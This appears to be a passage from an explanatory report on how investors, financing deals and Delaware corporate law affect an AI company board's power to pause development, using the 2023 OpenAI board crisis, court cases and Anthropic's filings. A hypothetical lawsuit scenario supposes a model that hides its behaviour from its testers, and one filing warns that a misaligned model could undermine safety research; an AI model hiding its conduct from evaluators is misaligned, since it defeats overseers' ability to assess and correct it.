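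Broadcom may not be free to forgive a missed payment, because it has made promises to other lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes $34.5 billion of loans, $30 billion of them supported by Broadcom, for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. In October, Broadcom announced a larger financing of the same kind in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A new company will borrow the money, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the chips' resale value, up to the amount of the loans that rank first for repayment.

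These arrangements give Broadcom a strong reason to insist that Anthropic pay its rent. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than what was owed on the loans, Broadcom could lose many times the roughly $1 billion it paid for Anthropic stock. The banks have even less reason to be patient, because they gain nothing if Anthropic acts carefully and becomes more valuable later.

KSL reports that Anthropic should be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Broadcom would probably rather renegotiate a delivery schedule than ruin such a large customer. Anthropic's board would therefore have a good chance of negotiating a delay to some deliveries, though Broadcom could ask for something in return.

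### If the company has already spent the money

An investor who demands a refund during a slowdown may find that the company has already spent the money on computing. How much the investor could recover then depends partly on whether the company owns its chips or rents capacity. If it owns chips, it could sell some or borrow against them, and a court might count the proceeds as available funds. If it rents, it has no chips to sell, and any unpaid rent on leases that are still running is a debt that comes before redemption.

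The company's models are harder to classify and may be worth far more than its chips. "Available" funds include money the company could readily raise by selling assets, so an investor could argue that the board should sell or license model weights to pay for the redemption. If the board had halted development because it thought the models were dangerous, selling or licensing them could defeat the purpose of the halt. A court would probably respect a documented decision not to sell, since the investor would have to prove something close to bad faith, but no Delaware court has decided such a case.

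It is also uncertain how much cash the board could keep for safety research. ThoughtWorks could hold back what it needed to stay in business, such as money for salaries during slow months. An AI company could argue the same about the cost of keeping its existing services running. A year of safety research that brings in no revenue is less clearly necessary for survival, unless the company can show that it would have no product to sell without that research. The board would have to defend its judgement every time it reviewed the redemption, as ThoughtWorks did for sixteen quarters.

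An unpaid redemption could also make it harder to raise money for a longer pause. New investors would not want their money used to pay existing investors, so they would probably ask the existing investors to suspend their redemption right first. The existing investors could then bargain over the slowdown even if no court would order the company to pay them.

The public descriptions of Anthropic's listed stock include no right to sell shares back to the company. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's Series C stock carries one. If Amazon's $50 billion of shares were redeemable, OpenAI could owe Amazon more during a slowdown than it is likely to have in spare cash, and would have to pay the rest as money became available.

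## What investors have done when an AI company's board acted against their wishes

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting any investor, and reinstated him less than five days later. Investors had no seat on the board and no known right to veto the dismissal. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made many of the private messages public, and several participants testified under oath, so this is now the best-documented conflict between a frontier AI company's board and its investors.

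The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. It did not announce a plan to slow down by delaying a model, stopping training or cutting spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff the day after the dismissal that the decision was not a response to wrongdoing in the company's safety practices.

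Safety was still part of the background. *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of lying and of creating an environment that made it harder to develop AI safely.

### From the dismissal to the return

Much of this sequence comes from the more than 200 court documents that GeekWire reviewed:

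- Friday, November 17: Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, and they removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of it 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Brockman and several researchers resigned.
- Saturday, November 18: Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff.
- Sunday, November 19: The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.
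- Monday, November 20: About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
- Tuesday, November 21: OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board of three.

Microsoft had a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions, but it did not help in 2023. According to a June 2019 OpenAI memo cited by GeekWire, OpenAI needed approval from the limited partners who had contributed most of the money before it could change its structure, make a payout to partners, merge or dissolve. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the total. But the memo's list, as GeekWire describes it, did not include dismissing the chief executive, and a company can lose nearly all its staff without formally dissolving. The same right later gave Microsoft a say over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

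### The money Microsoft had not yet delivered

Microsoft had a great deal to lose. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in the Musk case, sets out its three investments and the limit on what each could return:

| Agreed | Investment | Maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1bn | $20bn |
| March 2021 | $2bn | $12bn |
| January 2023 | $10bn | $60bn, rising 20% a year from 2025 |
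| Total | $13bn | $92bn before the increases |

The day after the dismissal, *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that Microsoft was providing its 2023 investment in tranches and that a significant part of it was cloud computing, not cash. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. If it had stopped both the funding and the cloud service, OpenAI would have lost money it was counting on and the servers it needed to run its products.

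Microsoft would have suffered too, since it had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and GitHub. But its licence would have let it keep running the existing models on its own servers, so it could probably have survived a split longer than OpenAI.

Albergotti described the outstanding money as leverage but did not report that Microsoft had threatened to use it. Lightcap told staff that Microsoft remained "fully committed" to the partnership. The investment contract is not public, and it was unclear from Albergotti's sources whether the sudden dismissal had breached it. The directors would have known how much money was outstanding, though, and could have worried about it without Microsoft mentioning it.

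### The offer to hire the staff

Microsoft's most effective step, preparing to hire OpenAI's staff into a new subsidiary, required no investor right. By Saturday evening its president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for the subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which Microsoft could register as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI, and about $32 million for each of the 770 employees.

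The offer mattered because a threat to resign is usually expensive to carry out. Suppose an employee would forfeit $5 million in unvested shares by leaving. That is a large loss if most colleagues stay, but a small one if most leave, because the shares would then be worth little. Each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do, and a nervous minority may stay. A new employer that replaces the shares makes it safe to leave whatever the others do.

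Toner similarly testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). She also said the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

She may have meant that letting OpenAI collapse would no longer stop or even delay the work. The same researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and no nonprofit board above it. A board that halted training for safety reasons could face the same problem if a rich investor offered to hire the whole research team.

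Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave together and he did not want recruiters to hire them away one by one. Courthouse News reports that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. In his deposition he called the plan "definitely not my preferred thing".

The order of events supports part of this. Researchers began resigning on Friday, before Microsoft had prepared anything, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend of a "whole horde" of employees promising to follow Altman. Microsoft did not start the revolt, but it made joining much less risky, whatever Nadella intended.

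### The employees' share sale and the threat of lawsuits

OpenAI's employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal led by Thrive Capital, a venture firm, that valued the company at $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had put the deal at risk. Losing it would have given hundreds of people a personal reason to want the dismissal reversed, but would not have left OpenAI with less cash, because the proceeds would have gone to the employees. Bloomberg reported that Thrive was among the investors seeking Altman's return, and the sale went ahead after he came back.

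This gave Thrive influence over the staff rather than the board. Public accounts do not establish that Thrive threatened to cancel the purchase. It may have been reluctant to buy shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company that might soon have no researchers. The effect on employees waiting to be paid would have been the same in either case.

Money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever had shares too, but when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had worried about losing them that weekend, he answered, "I was not concerned," according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He declined, on his lawyer's instructions, to say what they were worth.

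Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023) said some other investors were working with legal advisers because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. It was unclear whether they would sue, and Altman's return the next day removed their most urgent reason for doing so. The strength of any claim depends on what the nonprofit's directors legally owed them.

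The investors had different interests. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that venture firms feared their stakes might become worthless if Altman moved to Microsoft. Microsoft could have ended up with the staff and a licence to the models, while the venture firms kept shares in what remained. Microsoft's offer therefore put pressure on the venture firms as well as the directors, and gave the firms a strong reason to want Altman back at OpenAI.

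### How far Microsoft chose the new board

In *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return*, Mollman (2023) noted on the Sunday that Altman's return could mean changes to the board. Microsoft then took a direct part in those changes. On Tuesday, Altman texted Nadella and Scott to ask about possible directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott answered "strong strong no" to another. According to GeekWire, it emerged at the trial that Nadella had opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board later.

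GeekWire called this a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views. Bret Taylor, who became chair, said the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones.

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on the economist Larry Summers, but Altman accepted Summers, who joined the board. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat. Microsoft seems to have been able to keep out people it strongly disliked, at least while Altman wanted its support, but not to dictate the result.

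The changes to the board could have affected later decisions about safety. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board, as did Sutskever. Musk's lawyers argued that people chosen to protect Microsoft's financial interests had replaced directors with expertise in AI safety and governance. Nadella said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". A board chosen on that basis might be better at keeping a company stable and less inclined to order an expensive halt.

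### Investors, employees or a badly explained decision

The employees' threat is the best-supported immediate cause of the reversal. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his decision "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported. In his deposition he described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. He recalled Toner replying, in effect, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but thought this was definitely not such a case.

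The board also explained itself badly. Nadella said he could not get a clear answer from the directors about what Altman had done, and called the situation "amateur city". The directors gave Murati less than 24 hours' notice that they had chosen her to run the company. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the most serious allegations with the people involved.

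One of those allegations concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through a safety review before release. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. Evidence like this would have been weak support if the directors had wanted to defend the dismissal as a safety decision.

The secrecy had a purpose, however. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". If the directors had consulted Microsoft or prepared the staff, they might have lost the chance to act. A board planning a slowdown with its chief executive's agreement would have less need for surprise and could prepare its explanation in advance.

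Each explanation depends partly on the others. If the board had given a convincing account of Altman's conduct, fewer employees might have signed the letter. Without Microsoft's offer, some of those who signed might have been bluffing, and the directors might have held out longer. Investors strengthened the employees' threat to leave, but resignations had already begun on Friday, so the board probably could not have kept the company intact just by persuading Nadella to stay out of it.

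The witnesses had reasons to favor their own version of events. Toner had lost her board seat, and Nadella's company was a defendant accused of helping to take over a charity. GeekWire notes that the documents it reviewed in January were a partial record, which Musk's side had selected to support his claims. In their testimony, Toner and Nadella differed more about Microsoft's motives than about its actions.

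### Pressure through the next round

Microsoft's earlier dealings with OpenAI give a better idea of how an investor influences the pace of releases in ordinary times. According to Murati's deposition, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said the company needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing team in response.

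This worked much like a tranche with a revenue target, though Murati's account does not describe a contractual condition, and an outsider could not have found it in a charter or an investors' rights agreement. If a safety delay had put the $100 million at risk, OpenAI's managers would have had a financial reason to avoid the delay, with $10 billion at stake.

Microsoft also took an interest in launch dates. In January 2023, Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked if he had a preference, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". Altman had hoped to be ready by the end of January, but legal issues delayed the paid version until February 1, about a week after Microsoft made its $10 billion investment. The delay was too short to show how Microsoft would have reacted to a longer one.

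### Models that developers delayed or withheld

Developers have also held models back on safety grounds while investors were deciding whether to put in more money. In four cases the timing can be compared with a large investment:

| Model | What the developer did | Investment around that time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI withheld the full version from February to November 2019, citing possible misuse | Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1bn |
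| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work | Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest $10bn |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone can download | Altman postponed it in July 2025 for more safety tests; OpenAI released it in August | SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5bn in December 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic limited access from April 2026 to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws | Google agreed in April to invest up to $40bn, and Anthropic raised $65bn in May |

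These payments show that a company can restrict a model for safety reasons and still raise very large sums. They are weak evidence about whether investors would fund a company through a costlier slowdown. OpenAI had no commercial product that depended on GPT-2 in 2019, and it gives its open-weight models away. Microsoft was already using GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before the public release. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of its largest investors could use a model that was unavailable to the public. The developer did not stop training new models in any of the four cases.

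Investors may also have objected without withholding money, and their public silence is little evidence that they didn't. When the 2023 crisis ended, for example, Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board". The messages in which he and his colleagues had screened the board candidates became public more than two years later, and only because Musk sued. Most disagreements between a board and its investors never reach a court, so similar messages may never become public.

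Four safety delays without a public objection from investors would be only weak evidence that investors hadn't objected privately. Suppose investors privately object to half of all safety delays, and one objection in ten becomes public. Each delay then has a 5 percent chance of producing a public objection, so an outsider who followed four delays would see no objections about 81 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent of the time if investors never objected.

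Share sales are also a poor guide to investors' reactions while a company is private, since investors often need its permission to sell and may have few buyers. Anthropic's shares now trade on Nasdaq, so if its board withholds a model or halts training, anyone will be able to see how the share price changes, but not what Google or Amazon tells the board in private.

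## What directors owe investors, and terms that would protect a slowdown

Investors who cannot talk a board out of a slowdown can sue, as some OpenAI investors considered doing in November 2023. An investor could argue that the company breached its contract with them, which depends on the wording, or that the directors failed in their duties, which is hard to prove if the directors studied the question and had nothing personal to gain.

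### A lawsuit over a six-month halt

Suppose a private AI company worth $500 billion is a Delaware public benefit corporation. An investor paid $15 billion for preferred stock and owns 3 percent of the company. Tests show that the company's newest model hides some of its behaviour from its testers, so the board stops all training for six months, at an expected cost of $8 billion in lost profit. The investor thinks the board has overreacted and sues.

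The investor's lawyers would first look for a breach of contract. The investors' rights agreement might require consent to material budget changes, or the company might have promised to carry on business as usual until the last tranche arrived. If the halt breached such a clause, the board's good reasons would be no defence. The company, not the directors, would owe damages, and the investor would have to prove its loss. As in the ION case, the damages might be only what the company would have paid for the investor's consent.

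If no clause covered the halt, the investor could invoke the implied covenant of good faith, which lets a court add a term that both sides would clearly have agreed to if they had thought of it. Delaware courts seldom do this for a risk the parties could have foreseen. AI developers have warned investors for years that they might slow down, so an investor who wanted protection could have asked for it.

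In the claim against the directors, Delaware law generally treats the investor's loss as the company's, because the halt lowers the share price for every shareholder. The investor must therefore sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Before suing, the investor must also ask the board to bring the case, or show that too many directors are conflicted for the board to consider the request fairly.

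If the case survives that stage, the judge chooses one of three tests. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Trados Inc. S'holders Litig* (2013) sets them out:

| Test | When it applies | What a court asks | Likely use in a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Most directors are disinterested and independent | Whether the decision was a rational way to pursue the company's aims | A delayed release, a halt or a spending cut |
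| Enhanced scrutiny | The situation often tempts directors, as in a sale of the company or a takeover defence | Whether the directors had proper motives and acted reasonably | A sale to a safer rival |
| Entire fairness | Most directors have a conflict of interest | Whether the process and the price were both fair | Help for a rival in which most of the directors own stock |

The business judgment rule would almost certainly apply to the six-month halt. The investor's best argument would be that the directors had not informed themselves. A board that acted on a rumour would be vulnerable to that argument. OpenAI's directors might have been vulnerable in 2023 if they had defended Altman's dismissal as a safety decision, because Sutskever had not checked some of the most serious allegations in his memo. A board can avoid this by reading the test results, considering cheaper precautions and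 recording its reasons. Most Delaware charters also protect directors from paying damages for a merely careless decision.

### Trados and the preferred shareholder's contract

Trados made translation software and raised venture capital in 2000. Its revenue grew every year, but too slowly for its investors, and in 2004 their directors began looking for a way out. The board adopted a bonus plan that would pay executives for selling the company even if common shareholders received nothing. In 2005, a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million:

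- Executives received $7.8 million under the bonus plan.
- Preferred shareholders received $52.2 million of the $57.9 million that the charter promised them in a sale.
- Common shareholders received nothing. Without the bonus plan, they would have received $2.1 million.

A common shareholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going. Vice Chancellor Laster found that six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent. Two were executives in line for bonuses and three came from the venture firms. The sixth was nominally independent but had business ties to those firms that gave him a sense of "owingness", according to *In re Trados S'holder Litig*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. The directors therefore had to prove that the sale was fair.

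The directors won, although Laster criticised how they reached the decision. Unpaid dividends of 8 percent a year kept increasing what Trados owed its preferred shareholders. The common stock had no value before the sale under the company's business plan, so zero was a fair price for it.

Laster's account of directors' duties matters more for a slowdown than the result does. Under that account, directors serve the owners of whatever remains after contractual claims are paid, a principle he later applied in the ODN case. Liquidation preferences and vetoes are contractual claims, so the board must honour them as it must honour a loan or a lease, but it has no further duty to protect their value. Where the contract leaves the board a choice, directors should generally favour the common stock.

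Preferred shareholders can still rely on directors' duties when they claim a right they share with common shareholders. Some scholars would go further and have boards maximise the combined value of common and preferred stock. Laster rejected this approach partly because it did not explain why directors should protect preferred shareholders' contract rights but not those of creditors or employees.

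In the example, the investor could not complain that the halt had made its $15 billion liquidation preference less secure. It could complain that the halt had harmed the company, but so could an employee with a few common shares. The court would also give little weight to the fact that most shareholders opposed the halt. The opinion quotes an earlier judge's remark that "directors are not thermometers" registering shareholders' changing moods, and a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that choosing the time frame for corporate goals is part of directors' duty.

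Under Trados, a fund partner on the board who votes against a halt because the fund wants to sell its shares this year is putting the fund before the company, and could be the one who breaches a duty.

### How far an ordinary company can put safety above profit

In 2004, eBay bought 28.4 percent of craigslist, a classified-advertising website that charged for very few of its listings. Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned the rest. In 2008 they took three measures against eBay, and eBay sued. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* summarises the 2010 ruling. The court let them keep a staggered board, which stopped eBay from electing a director on its own, but cancelled a new issue of stock and a rights plan, or "poison pill", which makes it very expensive for an unwanted buyer to acquire more shares.

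Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted the rights plan to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. The Delaware Court of Chancery did not accept this as a proper corporate purpose. It held that concern for people other than shareholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". But under the business judgment rule, the court would not question rational decisions about how donations, higher wages or a particular culture might produce that value.

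The case leaves a board more room to halt a training run than many commentators suggest when they read it as a ban on putting anything above profit. The rights plan failed under enhanced scrutiny, which required the directors to justify it. A halt would normally face only the business judgment rule, and directors could give commercial reasons for it, since a disaster could bring lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers.

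The difficulty arises when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. If the company in the example continued training, there might be a 1 percent chance of an accident that caused $5 trillion of damage and made its shares worthless.

- Expected loss to shareholders from continuing: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion
- Expected damage to everyone: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion
- Cost of the halt: $8 billion

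At a 1 percent risk, shareholders lose $3 billion on average if the board halts, because a halt can't save them more than the company is worth. The halt is worth $42 billion more than it costs when everyone's gains and losses are counted, but the directors of an ordinary company would be unwise to record that as their only reason for halting. At a 2 percent risk, shareholders would also gain from the halt.

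The lawsuit also shows why an investor should plead both kinds of claim. eBay argued at length that Newmark and Buckmaster had violated their agreements with it, but it never formally claimed breach of contract, so the court did not rule on whether they had breached those agreements.

### What the law on public benefit corporations changes

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute, which sets the balancing duty for public benefit corporations, lets the directors in the example take the $42 billion into account. Their decision about that balance satisfies their duties to shareholders and the company if it is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

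In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain how directors' duties differ in a public benefit corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. A public benefit corporation's board could have given weight to that concern.

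But section 365 also protects a board that releases a risky model. If the directors had carefully considered the 1 percent risk and decided that the new model's benefits justified it, a court would probably defer to them too. The section also states that directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the company's purpose. So someone whom an unsafe model might harm cannot use the balancing requirement to force a halt.

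Under section 367, shareholders of a private company can sue to enforce the balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. The investor in the example qualifies with its 3 percent. At OpenAI's autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2 percent would be worth about $25 billion, so Microsoft could sue alone but most venture funds could not.

In a listed company, an investor needs only $2 million worth of shares to sue, if that is less than 2 percent of the company's shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and at that price 17,938 shares would be enough. The section's threshold depends on shares rather than votes, so Google and Amazon could sue over a slowdown even though their stock is non-voting. The listing ended investors' vetoes but allowed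 thousands more of them to bring this kind of lawsuit.

Outside shareholders would find it much harder to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. To sue, they need at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power, held for a year beforehand and throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. At the offer price, such a stake would cost more than $100 billion. Shareholders who thought the company was ignoring the Trust would mostly have to rely on the trustees, the founders or the company itself to enforce the agreement.

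Section 365 does not cancel a signed contract, because it governs only what directors owe shareholders. If refusing chips during the halt added $3 billion in damages, bringing the total cost to $11 billion, the directors could weigh that against the danger and still decide to halt. In the ODN case, Laster recognised that a board may sometimes break a contract and pay the damages. The company would still owe the $3 billion, as would OpenAI in the same position, even though OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety issues.

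### What Anthropic tells investors about slowing down

Anthropic warns investors in its registration statement that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that a misaligned model could undermine the company's own safety research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The insurance warning would help a board argue that a halt protects shareholders too.

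The filing also discloses that safety decisions can reduce sales. Sharma reports that Anthropic decides case by case whether to develop and release a model, and that its assessments may lead it to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. Anyone who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim that the company had hidden the possibility.

It is less clear how much profit Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. An investor could quote that warning as evidence that a long halt by Anthropic alone would do lasting damage.

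Anthropic is also cautious about stopping alone in other documents. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that the company published in June 2026, recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the report makes Anthropic's own slowdown conditional, and that in February the company had dropped a 2023 commitment to pause. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down together.

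None of these statements prevents Anthropic's board from halting alone. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

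The Trust may also find it harder to force a halt than its four board seats suggest. According to Ortutay, it elects only three directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that person's appointment or removal. Founders who opposed a halt might therefore be able to deny the Trust the fourth vote.

### OpenAI's warning and its promise to assist a rival

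OpenAI used to be much blunter with investors. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so.

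In the Charter, OpenAI also pledges to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that nears artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI expected to work out the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The Charter does not specify who would judge those odds or decide whether the rival is safe enough.

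The warning and the pledge gave OpenAI's board an unusually strong defense against a claim that it had neglected investors' profits. This was partly because the for-profit arm was then a limited liability company, and Delaware lets such a company's operating agreement reduce or remove managers' duties to investors. A corporation cannot remove its directors' duty of loyalty, so copying the warning into OpenAI's new charter would not have had the same effect.

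Neither document stopped investors from negotiating specific protections. SoftBank's restructuring condition and the 2024 refund clause both date from when the warning was in force. A board could not have invoked the pledge to collect money after missing the conditions for it, unless the funding contract made an exception. The *Akorn* ruling supports this, because an investor's knowledge of a risk did not remove its contractual right to withdraw.

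### Terms that would leave a board free

A company that wants to keep the freedom to slow down therefore has to write that freedom into each contract. Only some of the useful terms already exist in published documents.

| Term | What it would protect against | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment up front | Investors withholding a tranche | Anthropic's share sales in November 2026 |
| Payment on fixed dates | A missed target | SoftBank's 2026 instalments to OpenAI, though the full contract is private |
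| Non-voting shares | Investors voting out directors | Anthropic's Class N stock |
| Mission placed above profit | Claims that directors neglected returns | OpenAI's former operating agreement |
| Milestone dates that move during a safety halt | Losing a tranche because of the delay | None known; Amazon's letter to OpenAI delays payment during a redacted "Specified Event" |
| Safety exception to consent rights | A veto over budgets, executives or rescue funding | None known; some promises in NVCA's model agreement are subject to directors' duties |
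| Safety exception to the material adverse effect clause | An investor withdrawing because the halt hurt the business | None known; OpenAI's definition in its agreement with Amazon is private |

Payment up front is the simplest protection and works for any kind of slowdown, but the investor gives up the option to abandon a failing project and will want a lower share price in return. Investors give up less with non-voting shares, but these leave every contractual right in place. Google cannot vote against an Anthropic director, but it can still hold back its last $10 billion if Anthropic misses the revenue targets.

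A moving milestone would address that problem. The contract could extend each deadline by one day for every day of a certified safety halt, up to nine months. In the earlier example, a company had to raise quarterly revenue from $17 billion to $29 billion within nine months, and a safety delay froze its revenue for the first six. With six extra months, growth of 20 percent a quarter would bring revenue to $29.4 billion by the new deadline.

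The extra time would not help if customers had left during the delay. If growth resumed at only 15 percent a quarter, revenue would be $25.9 billion at the new deadline, and the company would still lose the tranche. To guard against this, a board could also ask for a lower target after a halt, but the investor would then bear a commercial loss as well as a delay.

An exception to investors' consent rights should cover more than the decision to halt training, since investors rarely have a veto over that. A board is more likely to need freedom to change the budget, dismiss an executive who refuses to comply, and raise money. Investors could agree in advance that the company may issue a fixed amount of senior stock during a halt, enough for perhaps a year of costs. They would know the most they could lose, and none of them could refuse to approve the funds unless training restarted.

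The adverse-effect exception should cover sales lost because of the halt, but an investor could fairly refuse to extend it to the problem that caused the halt. If a model has already helped criminals attack hospitals, the resulting lawsuits could ruin the company whether or not it stops training. The same exception must appear in any promise to carry on business as usual. Otherwise, an investor could withdraw because the company broke that promise, even if the adverse-effect clause didn't allow it to, as the hotel buyer did in *AB Stable*.

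Boards can make some preparations for a slowdown without investors' agreement. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving each launch, including which computing bills would continue and how cash and pay would change. A board that does this would still have time to renegotiate if it discovered a funding milestone that a delay could cause the company to miss.

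### Whether a safety exception would excuse ordinary failure

Investors have a good reason to resist these exceptions. A company whose new model is late or disappointing could announce a safety review to keep its funding. Outsiders would struggle to disprove the excuse, because the company holds the test results and can usually find some real risk to cite.

In the earlier example of 100 staged projects, 50 failing companies and 10 careful ones missed their release dates. Paying the second instalment gains the investor 120 on a good project and loses it 40 on a failing one. If every company could certify its own safety delay, all 60 would do so:

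- Gain on the 10 careful companies: 10 × 120 = 1,200
- Loss on the 50 failing ones: 50 × 40 = 2,000
- Net loss to the investor: 800

The investor would do better to refuse any exception, as in practice most investors seem to do.

An independent body could change that result by deciding which delays were genuine. If it approved nine of the 10 careful companies and wrongly approved five of the 50 failing ones, the investor would gain 1,080 and lose 200, leaving it 880 better off than with no exception. The body would not need to be very accurate, because if it approved the same nine careful companies, it could wrongly approve up to 27 failing ones before the investor lost money. This assumes, as before, that a safety delay does not reduce a good project's return.

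Microsoft and OpenAI have already agreed to a similar arrangement, under which an independent panel must confirm any declaration of artificial general intelligence. They were therefore willing to let outsiders settle a disputed technical question with a great deal of money at stake. A panel on safety halts would decide a narrower question, such as whether a model had failed a test that both sides named in advance.

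Existing safety bodies are less suitable. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the expertise and can halt a release, but an investor might not trust it to certify its own decision. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, but they choose directors who may have voted for the halt. Outside evaluators working inside the company, which Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept, would see the evidence directly. They would need secure funding and a guarantee that the company could not remove them for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

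Independence does not guarantee good judgement either. Jesse Fried, a co-author of the paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", told Fortune that OpenAI's directors had put investors at risk in 2023 and "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". A certifier could do less damage of that kind because it would decide only whether the investor still had to pay, and could not order a halt or dismiss anyone.

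A board may also have to stop training before any panel can meet. The contract could extend deadlines starting on the first day of the halt, and cancel the extension if the panel later rejected the board's reasons. The board could then act at once, but would risk losing the tranche if it could not support its decision with evidence.
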